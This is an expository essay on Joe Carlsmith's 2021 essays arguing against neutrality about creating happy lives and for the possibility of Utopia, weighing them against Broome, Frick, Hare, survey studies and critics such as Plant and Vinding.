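# Joe Carlsmith's essays on utopia and the value of creating happy lives

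## The essays and the view that creating happy people is neutral

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who writes about the long-term future of humanity and how it should affect what people do now. In early 2021 he was a doctoral student at Oxford and a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He had helped the philosopher Toby Ord with *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on the risk that humanity destroys itself or its prospects. He has since finished the doctorate and joined the AI company Anthropic.

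Between January and March 2021, Carlsmith posted three essays on his blog, Hands and Cities, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Actually possible* (2021), dated 18 January, is about how good life could become. Carlsmith refers the reader to Ord's book for how much of that life there could be. "Against neutrality about creating happy lives" followed on 14 March, and his website later listed it as *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* (2021). He posted the last essay, *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* (2021), on the forum on 22 March. In it, he cites the neutrality essay for the claim that creating wonderful lives is worthwhile, and *Actually possible* for the claim that a count of lives gives only a vague idea of what the future might hold.

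Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether anything of value is lost when happy people never come to exist. Many philosophers have thought that nothing of value is lost.

### Neutrality and its neighbours

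People who hold this view usually state it with a slogan that the philosopher Jan Narveson coined in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. More precisely, the fact that someone would have a wonderful life is not in itself a reason to create them. Believers in neutrality still count a new baby's effects on others, such as delighting its grandparents or straining its parents' budget, and leave out only the baby's own well-being.

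In *Should We Value Population?*, John Broome (2005) shows how ingrained the habit of treating new lives as neutral is. When engineers make a road safer, some of the people they save go on to have children, and the descendants will eventually far outnumber the people saved. Economists leave the descendants' well-being out when they value road safety, and hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake. A shortage of resources cannot explain the omission, because existing people also use up resources every year, and we work hard to keep them alive.

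The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating this pair of claims in 1967. One can accept neutrality about happy lives without taking a position on miserable ones, or even treat both as neutral, though few people accept that there is nothing against creating a child who will only suffer.

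Person-affecting views can justify neutrality. They hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If we also assume that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, then creating a happy person makes the world better for nobody, so it is neutral. Someone can also hold neutrality as an intuition, without relying on a theory.

Saying that future people do not matter at all goes further than saying that creating happy people is neutral. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* (2021), Carlsmith considered a bomb that will cripple a man named Bob, who is not yet born but will exist whatever the bomber does. Carlsmith knew of no philosopher who thinks it is fine to do whatever you like to Bob merely because he lives in the future. Neutrality concerns whether to create people, so it does not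 apply to Bob, whose existence is already settled.

The distinction is clearer in theory than in practice, because tiny disturbances change who meets whom and when they conceive, so almost any action soon alters which people will be born. If only those who will exist regardless of our choice count, very few future people qualify. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) cites the philosopher Michael Plant as concluding, roughly, from a view of this kind that the well-being of future beings does not count and that altruists should concentrate on long-lived creatures who already exist. Under Plant's premises, Bob's well-being still counts, but very few people are in his position.

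### Broome's argument

Carlsmith does not find neutrality intuitive, and he spends most of his essay trying to convey why. He also mentions more abstract arguments that he finds extremely strong. The best known is Broome's, which *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves's survey of theories about the value of populations, illustrates with a simple numerical example.

Worlds B1 and B2 each add the same extra person to world A. That person's lifetime well-being is 5 in B1 and 100 in B2, and everyone else's well-being is the same in all three worlds. If "neutral" means "equally good", then A is as good as B1 and as good as B2. Equality is transitive, so B1 is as good as B2. But B2 is plainly better, because it contains the same people as B1, and one of them is far better off while nobody is worse off.

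At most one level of well-being can therefore be neutral in this sense. Anyone above that level makes the world better by existing and anyone below it makes the world worse, which is what the intuition was meant to rule out.

A defender can answer that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good". Broome gives the standard example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with a mother who needs him and leaving to fight for the Free French. Neither option seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. This relation is not transitive, so A can stand in it to both B1 and B2 without contradiction. Broome grants this but raises a different objection.

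Suppose A contains a man at wellbeing level 80. In B, the man is still at 80 and there is also a woman at 30. In C, the man is at 70 and the woman is at 60. (The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Broome's.) C is better than B because the total is higher, the distribution is more equal and the worse-off person gains a great deal. B is not worse than A, because adding the woman was neutral. It follows that C is not worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that the man is worse off and the woman exists, so if adding her is neutral, the man's loss should make C worse than A. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it absorbs bad things, and in other examples good ones, so that the result is neither better nor worse.

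The practical consequence troubles Broome more. He expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people. It will also raise or lower the number of people who ever live, and such changes persist for generations. Under greedy neutrality, the change in population can cancel the badness of these deaths, so a warmed world is probably no worse than the alternative. Broome thinks this is absurd and gives up the neutrality intuition, although he shares it.

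Greediness is perhaps less damning than he makes it sound. If Sartre's student learns that the crossing to England will be a little rougher than expected, staying at home does not become the better choice. When two options can't be ranked, making one slightly worse often leaves them unranked. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that the intuition can survive Broome's criticisms if one interprets it correctly. But a defender who takes this line can no longer leave population out of the calculation, which was the main convenience of neutrality. The problems get worse as one applies incomparability more widely. Some philosophers hold that two worlds are incomparable whenever different people, or different numbers of people, exist in them. Greaves points out that these philosophers cannot say it would be worse to add one person whose arrival turns everyone else's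 life from bliss to hell.

Another response is to let the ranking of two worlds depend on which other worlds are available, as harm-minimising theories do. They define a person's harm in a world as the gap between her well-being there and the most she could have had in any available world, and they count it only if she exists in that world. If the only options are A and B1, or A and B2, nobody is harmed and the two worlds tie. If all three are available, B1 contains a harm of 95, because the extra person has 5 and could have had 100. B1 is then worse than both A and B2. Neutrality therefore holds in each choice between A and one of the B worlds, and B2 ranks above B1, as it should.

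This result is ingenious and not crazy as a rule for choosing, but it is strange as an account of which worlds are better, since B1 and A are the same two worlds whether or not anyone could have brought about B2. It also implies, awkwardly, that a couple who could have a child at welfare level 91 would have a reason to prefer no child over a child at level 90, however splendid a life at 90 is. Greaves takes this point from the philosopher Jacob Ross. And if two possible futures contain entirely different people, nobody in either could have done better in the other, so the simple version of the theory ranks a blissful future and a mediocre one as equally good. The philosopher Christopher Meacham has a more elaborate version that avoids this last problem by pairing people in one future with counterparts in the other.

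A bolder defender denies that anyone ever faces a choice among A, B1 and B2. Suppose a doctor can cure an unborn child's genetic condition. If the cure changes the genes enough, a different child results, and the options are no child, one child, or a different child. If the cure preserves the child's identity, then the child will presumably be born anyway, and "no child" is not an option. The defender concludes that the three-way choice is really two choices in sequence, first whether to create someone and then whether to benefit them.

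Fertility medicine seems to supply a counterexample. A couple with one fertilised egg in storage can decline to implant it, implant it by a cheap procedure that may injure the child, or implant it by a safe one. Broome's argument doesn't need such a case, though. It requires only that we can compare the three worlds, and we can. This looks like the weakest of the three ways to escape the argument.

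Broome thinks that neutrality may still hold as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by declining. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* states a similar principle, that other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. Carlsmith can accept this version of neutrality, which is the one that best withstands Broome's argument, because he claims that there is a reason to create a happy person but expressly stops short of claiming an obligation.

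### Risk, and Frick's defence of the asymmetry

Carlsmith's other abstract argument starts from a point nearly everyone accepts, that the prospect of a miserable life counts against creating it. Suppose a couple's child has a 99% chance of a life worth +50 and a 1% chance of a life worth −50. The good prospect contributes 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 and the bad one 0.01 × −50 = −0.5, for an expected value of +49. If happy lives are neutral and miserable ones are not, only the −0.5 remains. Every real birth carries some such risk, so having children looks wrong unless the benefits to other people outweigh it. The problem is worse if the bad parts of good lives count separately, because then the ordinary grief and illness in even a guaranteed +50 life count against creating it.

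One way to fix the view is to let the good in a prospective life offset the bad but never count as a reason to create that life. Each birth then gets a score equal to its expected value or zero, whichever is lower. The couple's +49 becomes 0, so they may have the child. This avoids the anti-natalist conclusion, but happiness now counts fully until the expected value reaches zero and not at all beyond that, and a defender needs to explain why.

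The philosopher Johann Frick has tried to explain why happiness and misery might give us such different reasons. Carlsmith opposes this project and cites Frick's doctoral thesis, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'* (Frick, 2014), as an example of it. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) is a later statement of Frick's view. Frick argues that philosophers have mistakenly treated well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always a gain. He proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing.

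Promises work this way. We have reason to make sure that if we make a promise, we keep it. We can do that by keeping the promises we make or by making none. So we have no reason to make promises just to keep them, but we do have a reason not to make one we know we will break. On Frick's account, we likewise have reason to make sure that if a person exists, her life goes well. Creating a happy person satisfies this principle, as does creating nobody, but creating a miserable person violates it, so the one principle explains both halves of the asymmetry. Frick also wants the account to explain why, if we are going to have a child, we should prefer the one who would be better off, even when the choice determines which child exists.

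Frick's view helps only partly with risk. Remaining childless is certain to satisfy the conditional, while the couple above have a 99% chance of satisfying it if they have a child. The child's interests still give them a reason against having the child and none in favour. Frick's defender can say that the parents' own wish for a child is enough to justify a small risk, much as wanting a house can justify signing a mortgage one might default on. That seems a fair description of how many parents think. But it means that the child's probable happiness plays no part in the justification, which is hard to believe.

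Philosophers treat Frick's account as the leading defence of the procreation asymmetry. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise it in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but judge it more plausible than earlier attempts. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Frick's paper as widely regarded as the best existing defence, then accuses him of three conceptual errors. One alleged error is that he uses the phrase "state-regarding reasons" first for reasons to bring valuable things into existence and later for something else. The analogy with promising raises a simpler doubt. Keeping a promise that nobody wanted is worth nothing to anyone, whereas a happy life is worth a great deal to the person who lives it. The dispute is about whether that worth can give us a reason to create the life before that person exists.

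### Whether ordinary people share the intuition

Broome calls neutrality "our commonest intuition". Carlsmith's main objection is that it has no such direct appeal, at least to him. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether people generally find neutrality intuitive, using nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants rated how good or bad it would be to add a new person to the world. They rated adding a happy person as good and adding an unhappy person as bad by roughly the same amount, contrary to both neutrality and the asymmetry. They rated adding a person whose happiness was exactly neutral at 4.23, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, which meant neither good nor bad. In other experiments, about populations that already exist, participants gave suffering more weight. In one, they judged a world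 of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people to be good on balance only if at least 72% were happy.

People's answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In a pilot study with 101 participants, the same researchers described a magical machine that could create a new adult at the push of a button. On a scale from 1 to 7, creating a happy person now scored 4.4, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. The researchers attributed this apparently strong support for the asymmetry to the machine and the button. Carlsmith's own thought experiments, in which a man called Wilbur creates Carlsmith and Carlsmith can create a man called Michael, also involve a person-creating machine. But he adds a detailed view of the life in question, which may explain why he responds differently.

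An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion as the main experiments. Spears described a couple deciding whether to have another child and asked whether it was relevant that the child's life would be full of happiness, or full of suffering. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly 75% of participants thought both facts were relevant, while only 15% thought just the suffering was. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that confounding factors make the study invalid. One possible confounder is that happy children are a joy to their parents. A participant could call the child's happiness relevant for that reason, and a believer in neutrality would agree.

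In another of Spears's surveys, participants ranked populations of different sizes and could call them equal. When comparing 10 billion people with excellent lives to many more people with equally excellent lives, 46% thought the larger population was better.

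## The argument from gratitude and the golden rule

Carlsmith's own case against neutrality starts from how he feels about being alive. In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, he lists things he has loved, including dogs, oceans, reeds in the snow and a curb where he used to sit with friends after school. If he learned he was about to die, he would think of how precious all this had been. "Good" seems to him too thin a word for such a life. His attitude is closer to devotion than to a judgement that he got a fair deal.

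He then asks whether he could be grateful for having been created. It is hard to thank our parents for choosing us in particular, because most of them just wanted a child. So Carlsmith imagines a man named Wilbur, who has a machine that can create Carlsmith. The machine can first show Wilbur the whole life Carlsmith would have, including the pain and boredom. To use it, Wilbur would have to give up a lovely walk to a café and spend a few mildly unpleasant hours adjusting instruments and filling in forms. If Wilbur did this, Carlsmith would thank him as solemnly as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would pay him if he'd take the money.

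Next, Carlsmith imagines standing at the machine himself, choosing between creating a man named Michael and going for a walk. He pictures Michael as a child lying face down in wet grass, and as a teenager on top of a water tower. He then pictures a fight with the woman Michael loves, months of regret, a child of his own, a retirement party, and Michael dying of stomach cancer, weeping with gratitude for everything he has had. Carlsmith does not feel indifferent about whether Michael gets to live.

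We can set the argument out in steps:

1. Carlsmith's life is precious to him.
2. If Wilbur saw that whole life and gave up a pleasant walk to create it, Carlsmith's gratitude would be fitting.
3. Such gratitude is fitting only if Wilbur did something significant for Carlsmith.
4. So Wilbur did something significant for Carlsmith.
5. Michael's life would mean as much to Michael as Carlsmith's means to him.
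6. So by creating Michael, Carlsmith would do something just as significant for Michael.
7. We should treat others as we would want them to treat us in similar circumstances.
8. So Carlsmith has a reason to create Michael.

Carlsmith leaves step 3 unstated. Step 7, the golden rule, adds a requirement of consistency. If Carlsmith would not want Wilbur to be neutral about creating him, he should not be neutral about creating Michael. Even without the rule, being able to do something significant for someone with little sacrifice already seems to be a reason to do it.

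Carlsmith's case for creating Michael appeals to what this particular man would care about, not to the total amount of good in the world. He compares creating Michael to inviting him to a party he would be glad to have attended, and insists that he is not treating Michael as a container for extra goodness. People with person-affecting views distrust appeals to the world's total and ask whom an extra happy life is good for. Carlsmith answers that it is good for Michael. If he is right, someone who cares only about what happens to particular people can still have a reason to create new ones. But his argument depends on whether creating someone can be good for that person, a question that an appeal to the total would avoid.

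Carlsmith's conclusion is modest. He does not say that he owes it to Michael to create him, or that he would wrong Michael by going for the walk. On Clearer Thinking, he separated whether we have any reason to create happy people from how much that reason weighs. Worries about overpopulation, or about a duty to have as many children as possible, may bear only on the weight. He said that a life barely worth living is barely worth creating. He also grants that we feel a stronger pull to help people who already exist, and thinks this is the best intuitive support for something like neutrality. That stronger pull is still compatible with having a weaker reason to create happy people.

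Carlsmith may not be able to stop there. Someone who went for a walk instead of saving a stranger's life would do something terrible. If creating Michael is nearly as significant for Michael as a rescue would be for the stranger, wanting to go for a walk seems a weak excuse for not creating him. Carlsmith needs a difference between creating and saving that makes creating someone less obligatory but still leaves a reason to do it.

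### Hare's earlier version

The philosopher R. M. Hare did conclude that we have a duty to have children. *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (Hare 1975) extends the rule from what we wish others to do to us to what they have already done: "we should do to others what we are glad was done to us". If I am glad that nobody aborted me, then, other things equal, I should not abort a fetus that would become someone glad to be alive. I am also glad that my parents conceived me, so the same reasoning applies to conceiving a child. Hare compares the egg and sperm to two keys that open one door. If I have a duty to open it, it makes no difference that one key is already in the lock and the other is in my trousers.

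These duties can conflict, and Hare settles the conflicts by asking us to imagine living the lives of everyone affected, in random order, including the non-existence of anyone who isn't born. Suppose a fetus would grow into a miserable adult, and the mother will have another, happy child only if she ends this pregnancy. One of the two children goes unborn either way, but ending the pregnancy gives us a happy life instead of a miserable one, so she should end it. In most cases, the present fetus is much more likely to be born than a later child (Hare puts its chance at about 80%), so the presumption is against abortion.

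The same method implies a limit on population, because at some point an extra person burdens others by more than he gains. Hare says the resulting policy is the one classical utilitarians would choose by adding up everyone's well-being, so his argument moves from one person's gladness to the total view. Carlsmith does not take that step in his essay, though he would need some way of weighing Michael's interests against everyone else's.

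Gladness seems a weak basis for a duty. Critics have pointed out that a bank robber may be glad nobody interfered with the robbery, but that does not mean he should let other robbers get away. A better principle would start from what we think others were obliged to do for us, and few of us think our parents were obliged to create us for our own sake. Carlsmith's version is less vulnerable to this objection because he never says that Wilbur had to create him. Letting the robber escape also benefited the robber, but it was wrong because of the loss to the bank's customers, whereas the only loss in creating Michael is an afternoon.

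Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, accepts Hare's reasoning only for some choices. In one of two cases he takes from Derek Parfit, a pregnant woman can have a treatment that will prevent her child's disability. In the other, a woman who is not yet pregnant can wait three months and conceive a healthy child instead of a disabled one. Giubilini agrees with Parfit that the first woman should have the treatment and the second should wait, although waiting means that a different child is born. McMahan (2013) describes a similar choice between creating someone who would live 80 years and someone who would live 60, and says there seems to be a moral reason to choose the longer life.

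In all these cases someone will exist whatever we decide, and Giubilini thinks Hare's argument works only when that is true. It isn't true of abortion, or of Wilbur's choice, since nobody takes Carlsmith's place if Wilbur goes for his walk. But the restriction needs a defence. If Michael's happiness is a reason to create him rather than a less happy man, it is odd that it should stop being a reason when the alternative is to create no one.

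### Whether gratitude for being created makes sense

We normally thank people for making us better off. Commenting on *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, Michael Plant argued that Wilbur cannot have made Joe better off by creating him. Plant drew on unpublished work by the philosopher Ralf Bader to argue against comparativism, the claim that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. He argued that "better for Joe" compares two lives of Joe's. If Joe never exists, one of them is missing, and the comparison is as incomplete as "Joe is to the left of". Nor can we give the missing life a score of zero, because someone who never exists has no level of happiness, just as someone with no bank account has no balance rather than a balance of zero.

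Carlsmith had already offered two answers to this problem. One, from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, is that being created can be good for someone without being *better* for them than the alternative. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, likewise defends principles that recognise "existential benefits". The other is to accept comparativism even though Carlsmith exists in only one of the two situations. He does not choose between them. In his reply to Plant he leaned towards comparativism, partly because "Joe would prefer to live" seems like it could be true even if Joe never exists. But he is more confident that he can be glad to be alive than he is in any premise about what a betterness relation requires.

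Plant called the "good for" option a linguistic sleight of hand. He thinks he is glad to be alive too, but one can still ask whether the gladness is justified, which reopens the argument about comparativism. He is right that a feeling can be mistaken. Gratitude may be a response to Wilbur's kindness rather than to any benefit, which would undermine step 3. If a friend gives up an afternoon to fix your car and fails, you thank them anyway. But you don't thank them as though they had saved your life, and gratitude that strong is hard to explain without mentioning what Wilbur gave.

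Plant's objection also has an awkward consequence for miserable lives. Suppose Wilbur knowingly creates someone who will only ever be in pain. If existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, it can't be worse either, so Wilbur has not made this person worse off. Yet the person's resentment would surely be fitting. Plant largely accepts the consequence, telling another commenter, jackmalde, that he was inclined towards a symmetrical view, on which a child's own prospects, good or bad, do not count when we decide whether to create it. Jackmalde found it bonkers that creating miserable lives might be neutral, and most people will agree. One can say instead that a terrible life is bad for the person who has it without being worse for them than never existing. But Plant calls this idea a sleight of hand, and anyone who uses it for misery needs to explain why a wonderful life isn't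 good for the person who has it in the same sense.

Even so, if creating Michael is good for him, that may not be enough to show that we have a reason to create him, as Carlsmith concludes. Giubilini quotes the bioethicist John Harris, who holds that starting someone's life is good for that person, but that failing to start it would not have been worse for him. Harris uses this to reject arguments like Hare's. Carlsmith also needs the claim that we have reason to give people good things even when nobody would be worse off without them.

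Comparativism would make that step easier, but if existing is better for Joe than never existing, then never existing would apparently have been worse for him, even though there would have been no Joe. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, discuss Ingmar Persson's attempt to defend this claim. More cautious comparativists say only that if Joe exists, existing is better for him than never existing.

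Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the usual metaphysical argument against comparativism proves too much, because its crucial premise implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. The claim that being healthy is better for Joe than being ill shows how this could happen. Joe might never have existed, and then there would have been no Joe for health to be better for. If a comparison about Joe is true only when it would have been true whatever had happened, this one fails, although Joe exists in both of the situations it compares.

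Plant had seen slides of Greaves and Cusbert's work and complained that they were defending a relation between a person and two worlds, whereas Bader's relates two lives. In the published paper, they propose a relation between possible lives, meaning ways things might go for a given person, which is closer to Bader's. This leaves open whether never existing is one of the ways things might go for Joe, and they say that their account neither requires comparativism nor counts against it. They have weakened a popular objection to comparativism, but Carlsmith would need more than that to show that Wilbur made him better off.

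Seeing creation as a gift might also seem to excuse too much. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked about someone who creates people to work in a coal mine for 20 years, knowing that their lives will still be slightly worth living. Carlsmith answered that once these people exist, it is wrong not to give them a better life if one can. That answer deals with ordinary cases, but he admitted that it gets complicated if the creator has arranged in advance to be unable to improve their lives.

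### Whether the golden rule covers people who may never exist

If Carlsmith walks away from the machine, Michael won't mind. A miserable person we create can complain about it, but a happy person we don't create cannot. MichaelStJules, another commenter, made this idea more precise by asking, for each outcome, whether the person in it has grounds to prefer another. If Michael exists and is miserable, he does. If he exists and is happy, he has no grounds to prefer never existing. If he does not exist, he ranks no outcomes, so nothing counts against that outcome. Creating a happy Michael and creating nobody are therefore both permissible, but creating a miserable Michael is not.

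The philosopher George Sher raised a related objection to Hare, that before we apply the golden rule to possible people, we have to show that it applies to them. Hare had anticipated this, and thought it would be strange if performing an act made it impossible for the act to be wrong. He also imagined that we behave badly enough to halve the size of the next generation. If that treats the next generation badly, he argued, then so does behaving so much worse that there is no next generation. But a believer in neutrality can deny that merely shrinking a generation is bad for it, so the example shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Hare.

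Hare goes further than Carlsmith and suggests that never existing harms the person who would have existed. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists him among the comparativists. Moral actualism is at the other extreme. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines it as the view that only people who have existed, do exist or will exist give us moral reasons. This view would exclude Michael from consideration, at least until someone creates him. It also seems to exclude the miserable person while we are deciding whether to create him.

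The appeal to complaints works best as an argument against a duty to create happy people. If nobody could ever complain, Carlsmith plausibly wrongs nobody by taking his walk, and this gives him the difference he needed between creating Michael and rescuing a stranger. But it does not show that avoiding complaints is our only reason to act. Someone has a reason to give a stranger an expensive present, even though the stranger would not have complained without it. A believer in neutrality will reply that the decisive difference is that the stranger already exists, and it is hard to see what further argument would settle the matter.

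Carlsmith's wording of the rule is slightly off. He says he would want others to give him a chance to live, but if they hadn't, he would not have existed to want anything. Hare's version avoids this problem because it starts from the gladness of someone who already exists.

### Michael's betrayal and cancer

The commenter antimonyanthony found the essay moving but still thought it would be cruel to create Michael. The betrayal and the cancer matter more to this critic than the joys do, and the difference is in kind as well as amount. Failing to invite Michael to the party does not seem cruel to antimonyanthony, but telling him in his worst moments that the party will make up for them seems like little comfort. The commenter compares this to letting the happy Michael outvote the miserable one.

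The writer Magnus Vinding has defended similar views, notably in criticising the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill claimed that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. Vinding replies that many arguments support only the claim about suffering. One is that suffering is bad and worth preventing, but the absence of pleasure is a problem only if someone is deprived of it, and an uncreated Michael is deprived of nothing. On some theories, including ones going back to Epicurus, happiness is just the absence of cravings and other disturbances, so a life can be more or less troubled but not positively good in itself.

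Vinding adds that someone can accept that Michael's joys are good and still deny that they make up for extreme suffering. He cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they would not accept a single minute of extreme suffering in their own lives for any amount of happiness. Imposing such a trade on someone else is harder to justify than accepting it for oneself.

These arguments do not show that Michael would be better off uncreated. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper accepts the kind of asymmetry on which the philosopher David Benatar bases his case against having children, but denies that it makes never existing better.

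Vinding and another commenter, Teo Ajantaival, also suspect that we confuse what a life is worth in itself with what it does for other people. Ajantaival suggests imagining isolated lives, as if each person lived in a separate simulation. Carlsmith's portrait of Michael makes this confusion easy, since Michael is a father and a colleague, and many of the best scenes involve other people.

Carlsmith answered Plant on the forum but not antimonyanthony, though the essay itself contains part of a reply. Carlsmith suspects, on what he admits is little evidence, that neutrality appeals to people who are ambivalent about life, and he warns against projecting that ambivalence onto others. Many people in very hard circumstances love their lives and want to go on living. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks life offers only small pleasures between stretches of boredom, and it makes the Epicurean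 theories harder to believe. But antimonyanthony has also known profound joys and would happily share them if doing so had no downside.

Carlsmith trusts the judgment of Michael as an old man, who looks back on his whole life and is grateful. Antimonyanthony disagrees, and thinks that Michael in agony has a claim that his gratitude at other times cannot override. We usually side with the person looking back. Marathon runners may want nothing more than to stop at the twentieth mile, but we believe them when they say afterwards that the race was worth it. Siding with the older Michael seems right for his months of regret. It is less clear that it's right for the worst kinds of pain, and Carlsmith's love of life does little to settle that question.

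Unlike the runners, people who are created did not consent. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (Magnusson, 2026) examines the argument that having children is always morally problematic because it imposes serious harm on them without their consent. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient to prevent something worse, but a child who is never conceived is in no danger. Carlsmith's machine partly answers this objection, because Wilbur has seen the whole life and knows that the person living it will be glad of it. Parents have no such assurance, so the gratitude argument is strongest in a situation that nobody is ever in. Any judgment about real births must also weigh the risk of a bad life.

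How much blame someone deserves for creating a person with a bad life may also depend on whether they knew how that life would go. Antimonyanthony had called it uncontroversial that creating someone with a bad life seriously wrongs that person. The commenter Larks doubted that people with unfortunate lives generally think their parents wronged them, and Denise Melchin suggested that they might if their parents had known in advance. Antimonyanthony then explained that the claim was about a creator who, like Wilbur, knows for certain how good or bad the life will be.

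### Feeling as evidence

Plant's first complaint was that Carlsmith had not seriously engaged with the opposing view and was "poetically tugging your readers' intuitions in a particular direction". Hare might have sympathised, since he criticised the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson for parading examples before her readers and asking what they would say. He thought their answers might only reflect how they were brought up, and he wanted to base the golden rule on the logic of moral concepts instead.

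Carlsmith replied that he was targeting the claim that neutrality is directly intuitive, and that he made the choice vivid to show how it strikes him. Plant wondered what this could achieve, since some people have the intuition and others don't. Carlsmith thought the debate would change if people started from the view that we have strong reasons to create happy lives, and treated the metaphysics as a puzzle about how to make sense of those reasons.

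Carlsmith has the stronger case on this narrow point. People who defend neutrality as obvious have to account for the many people who, the surveys suggest, don't find it obvious. But neither Bader's argument nor antimonyanthony's depends on neutrality being obvious. The essay is also selective about what it makes vivid. Carlsmith describes Michael's life in detail and weighs it against a walk. If the alternative were an afternoon with a lonely neighbour, and he described her just as lovingly, many readers might leave the machine alone without being at all neutral about Michael.

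## What Carlsmith means by Utopia and why he thinks it is possible

Michael's life is an ordinary good life of our own time, and Carlsmith thinks lives could become far better. In *Actually possible*, he compares the gap between a fixed-up version of today's world and the best possible future to the gap between being asleep and being awake. He follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling a profoundly good future "Utopia". He thinks we could really build one, and that it is possible now in the way that laptops were possible before anyone had invented them.

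### Concrete and sublime Utopias

A concrete Utopia is specific and familiar in scale. One of Carlsmith's friends, perhaps joking, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Most Utopias in novels are also concrete, and tend to contain recognisable humans with different rules about property or sex. George Orwell complained that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. Carlsmith is less bothered by this. Some people say they would hate singing hymns in heaven, but he thinks the hymns there could be really good. He worries instead that concrete Utopias are too small.

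Bostrom imagined the great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing plentiful bananas as an advantage. We do have all the bananas we want, but an ape who expected only bananas would have missed nearly everything about human life, because it lacked the mind to understand the rest. Carlsmith thinks we are in the same position when we imagine Utopia, if our descendants can greatly enhance their own minds. He concedes that if human biology and intelligence stay as they are, concrete visions are more likely to be roughly right. He says the case for careful enhancement is extremely strong, but postpones discussing the objections to it.

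People who imagine a sublime Utopia emphasize that we can't comprehend it. Carlsmith uses two pictures of heaven to show how this differs from imagining a concrete Utopia. In the concrete heaven, angels sing hymns and you see your family again. In the sublime one, you are united with God in perfect love, in a way no finite mind can grasp. Nobody can object to the sublime heaven because they dislike hymns, but it is also hard to look forward to. Similarly, a hell described as "separation from God" frightens people less than one described as torture. If we can say nothing about a Utopia except that it is wonderful, we have no reason to want it.

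Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, found a similar dilemma when he asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky argues that detailed descriptions sound dull because nobody in them struggles with anything. He says they also sound homogeneous, because a writer who describes one way of life seems to be imposing it on everyone, and alien, because they leave out so much of what we value about our own lives. In the novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Each sounds like an improvement, yet Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. A writer can avoid this by promising only freedom and plenty, as the best-rated description in his survey did. But that gives readers little to picture,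 and Karnofsky cites Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* as an example.

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both conclude that unappealing descriptions of utopia are weak evidence about how good the future could be. Carlsmith attributes these descriptions to our limited minds, and on Clearer Thinking he added that authors often write utopias to comment on the politics of their day. Karnofsky thinks the problem is that utopia is hard to describe, and he tries to make describing it easier. *Visualizing Utopia* starts with today's world minus cancer and gradually moves towards a world of constant pleasure. In one of the worlds in between, artists make a "song" in which the listener lives through fifty simulated years, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune.

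Carlsmith expects people to improve the world in small steps, with some trying each change before others do. Someone from 300 years ago would find much of our world horrifying, but might have accepted it one change at a time. This is a good answer to the complaint that utopias sound alien, but it gives less assurance that the steps lead somewhere good, because people can also get used to things that are bad for them.

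Dullness may be the hardest of Karnofsky's problems to solve. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning once technology had made human effort unnecessary, and wonders what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure. Carlsmith is drawn to pictures of heaven as a journey that goes ever deeper, but he admits that in a physical Utopia, with finite resources, the journey could be long but not endless.

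### Extrapolating from life's best moments

To make a sublime Utopia more concrete, Carlsmith borrows a method from Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which a possible future self writes to present-day humans. The writer asks readers to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or in a conversation on a terrace at night, when they thought that life could be like this. The "soot" of ordinary life soon covers that moment. Carlsmith prefers the 2008 text to Bostrom's 2020 revision, where the writer says that even our best moments are no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Reaching Utopia would take three transformations: defeating ageing and disease, enlarging the mind, and rebuilding our capacity for well-being.

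Carlsmith argues that our best experiences show life can be at least that good. Fairly small changes in brain chemistry produce these experiences, and the brain is nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. He concludes that minds could go much further in the same direction, and that we would value this if we understood what it was like.

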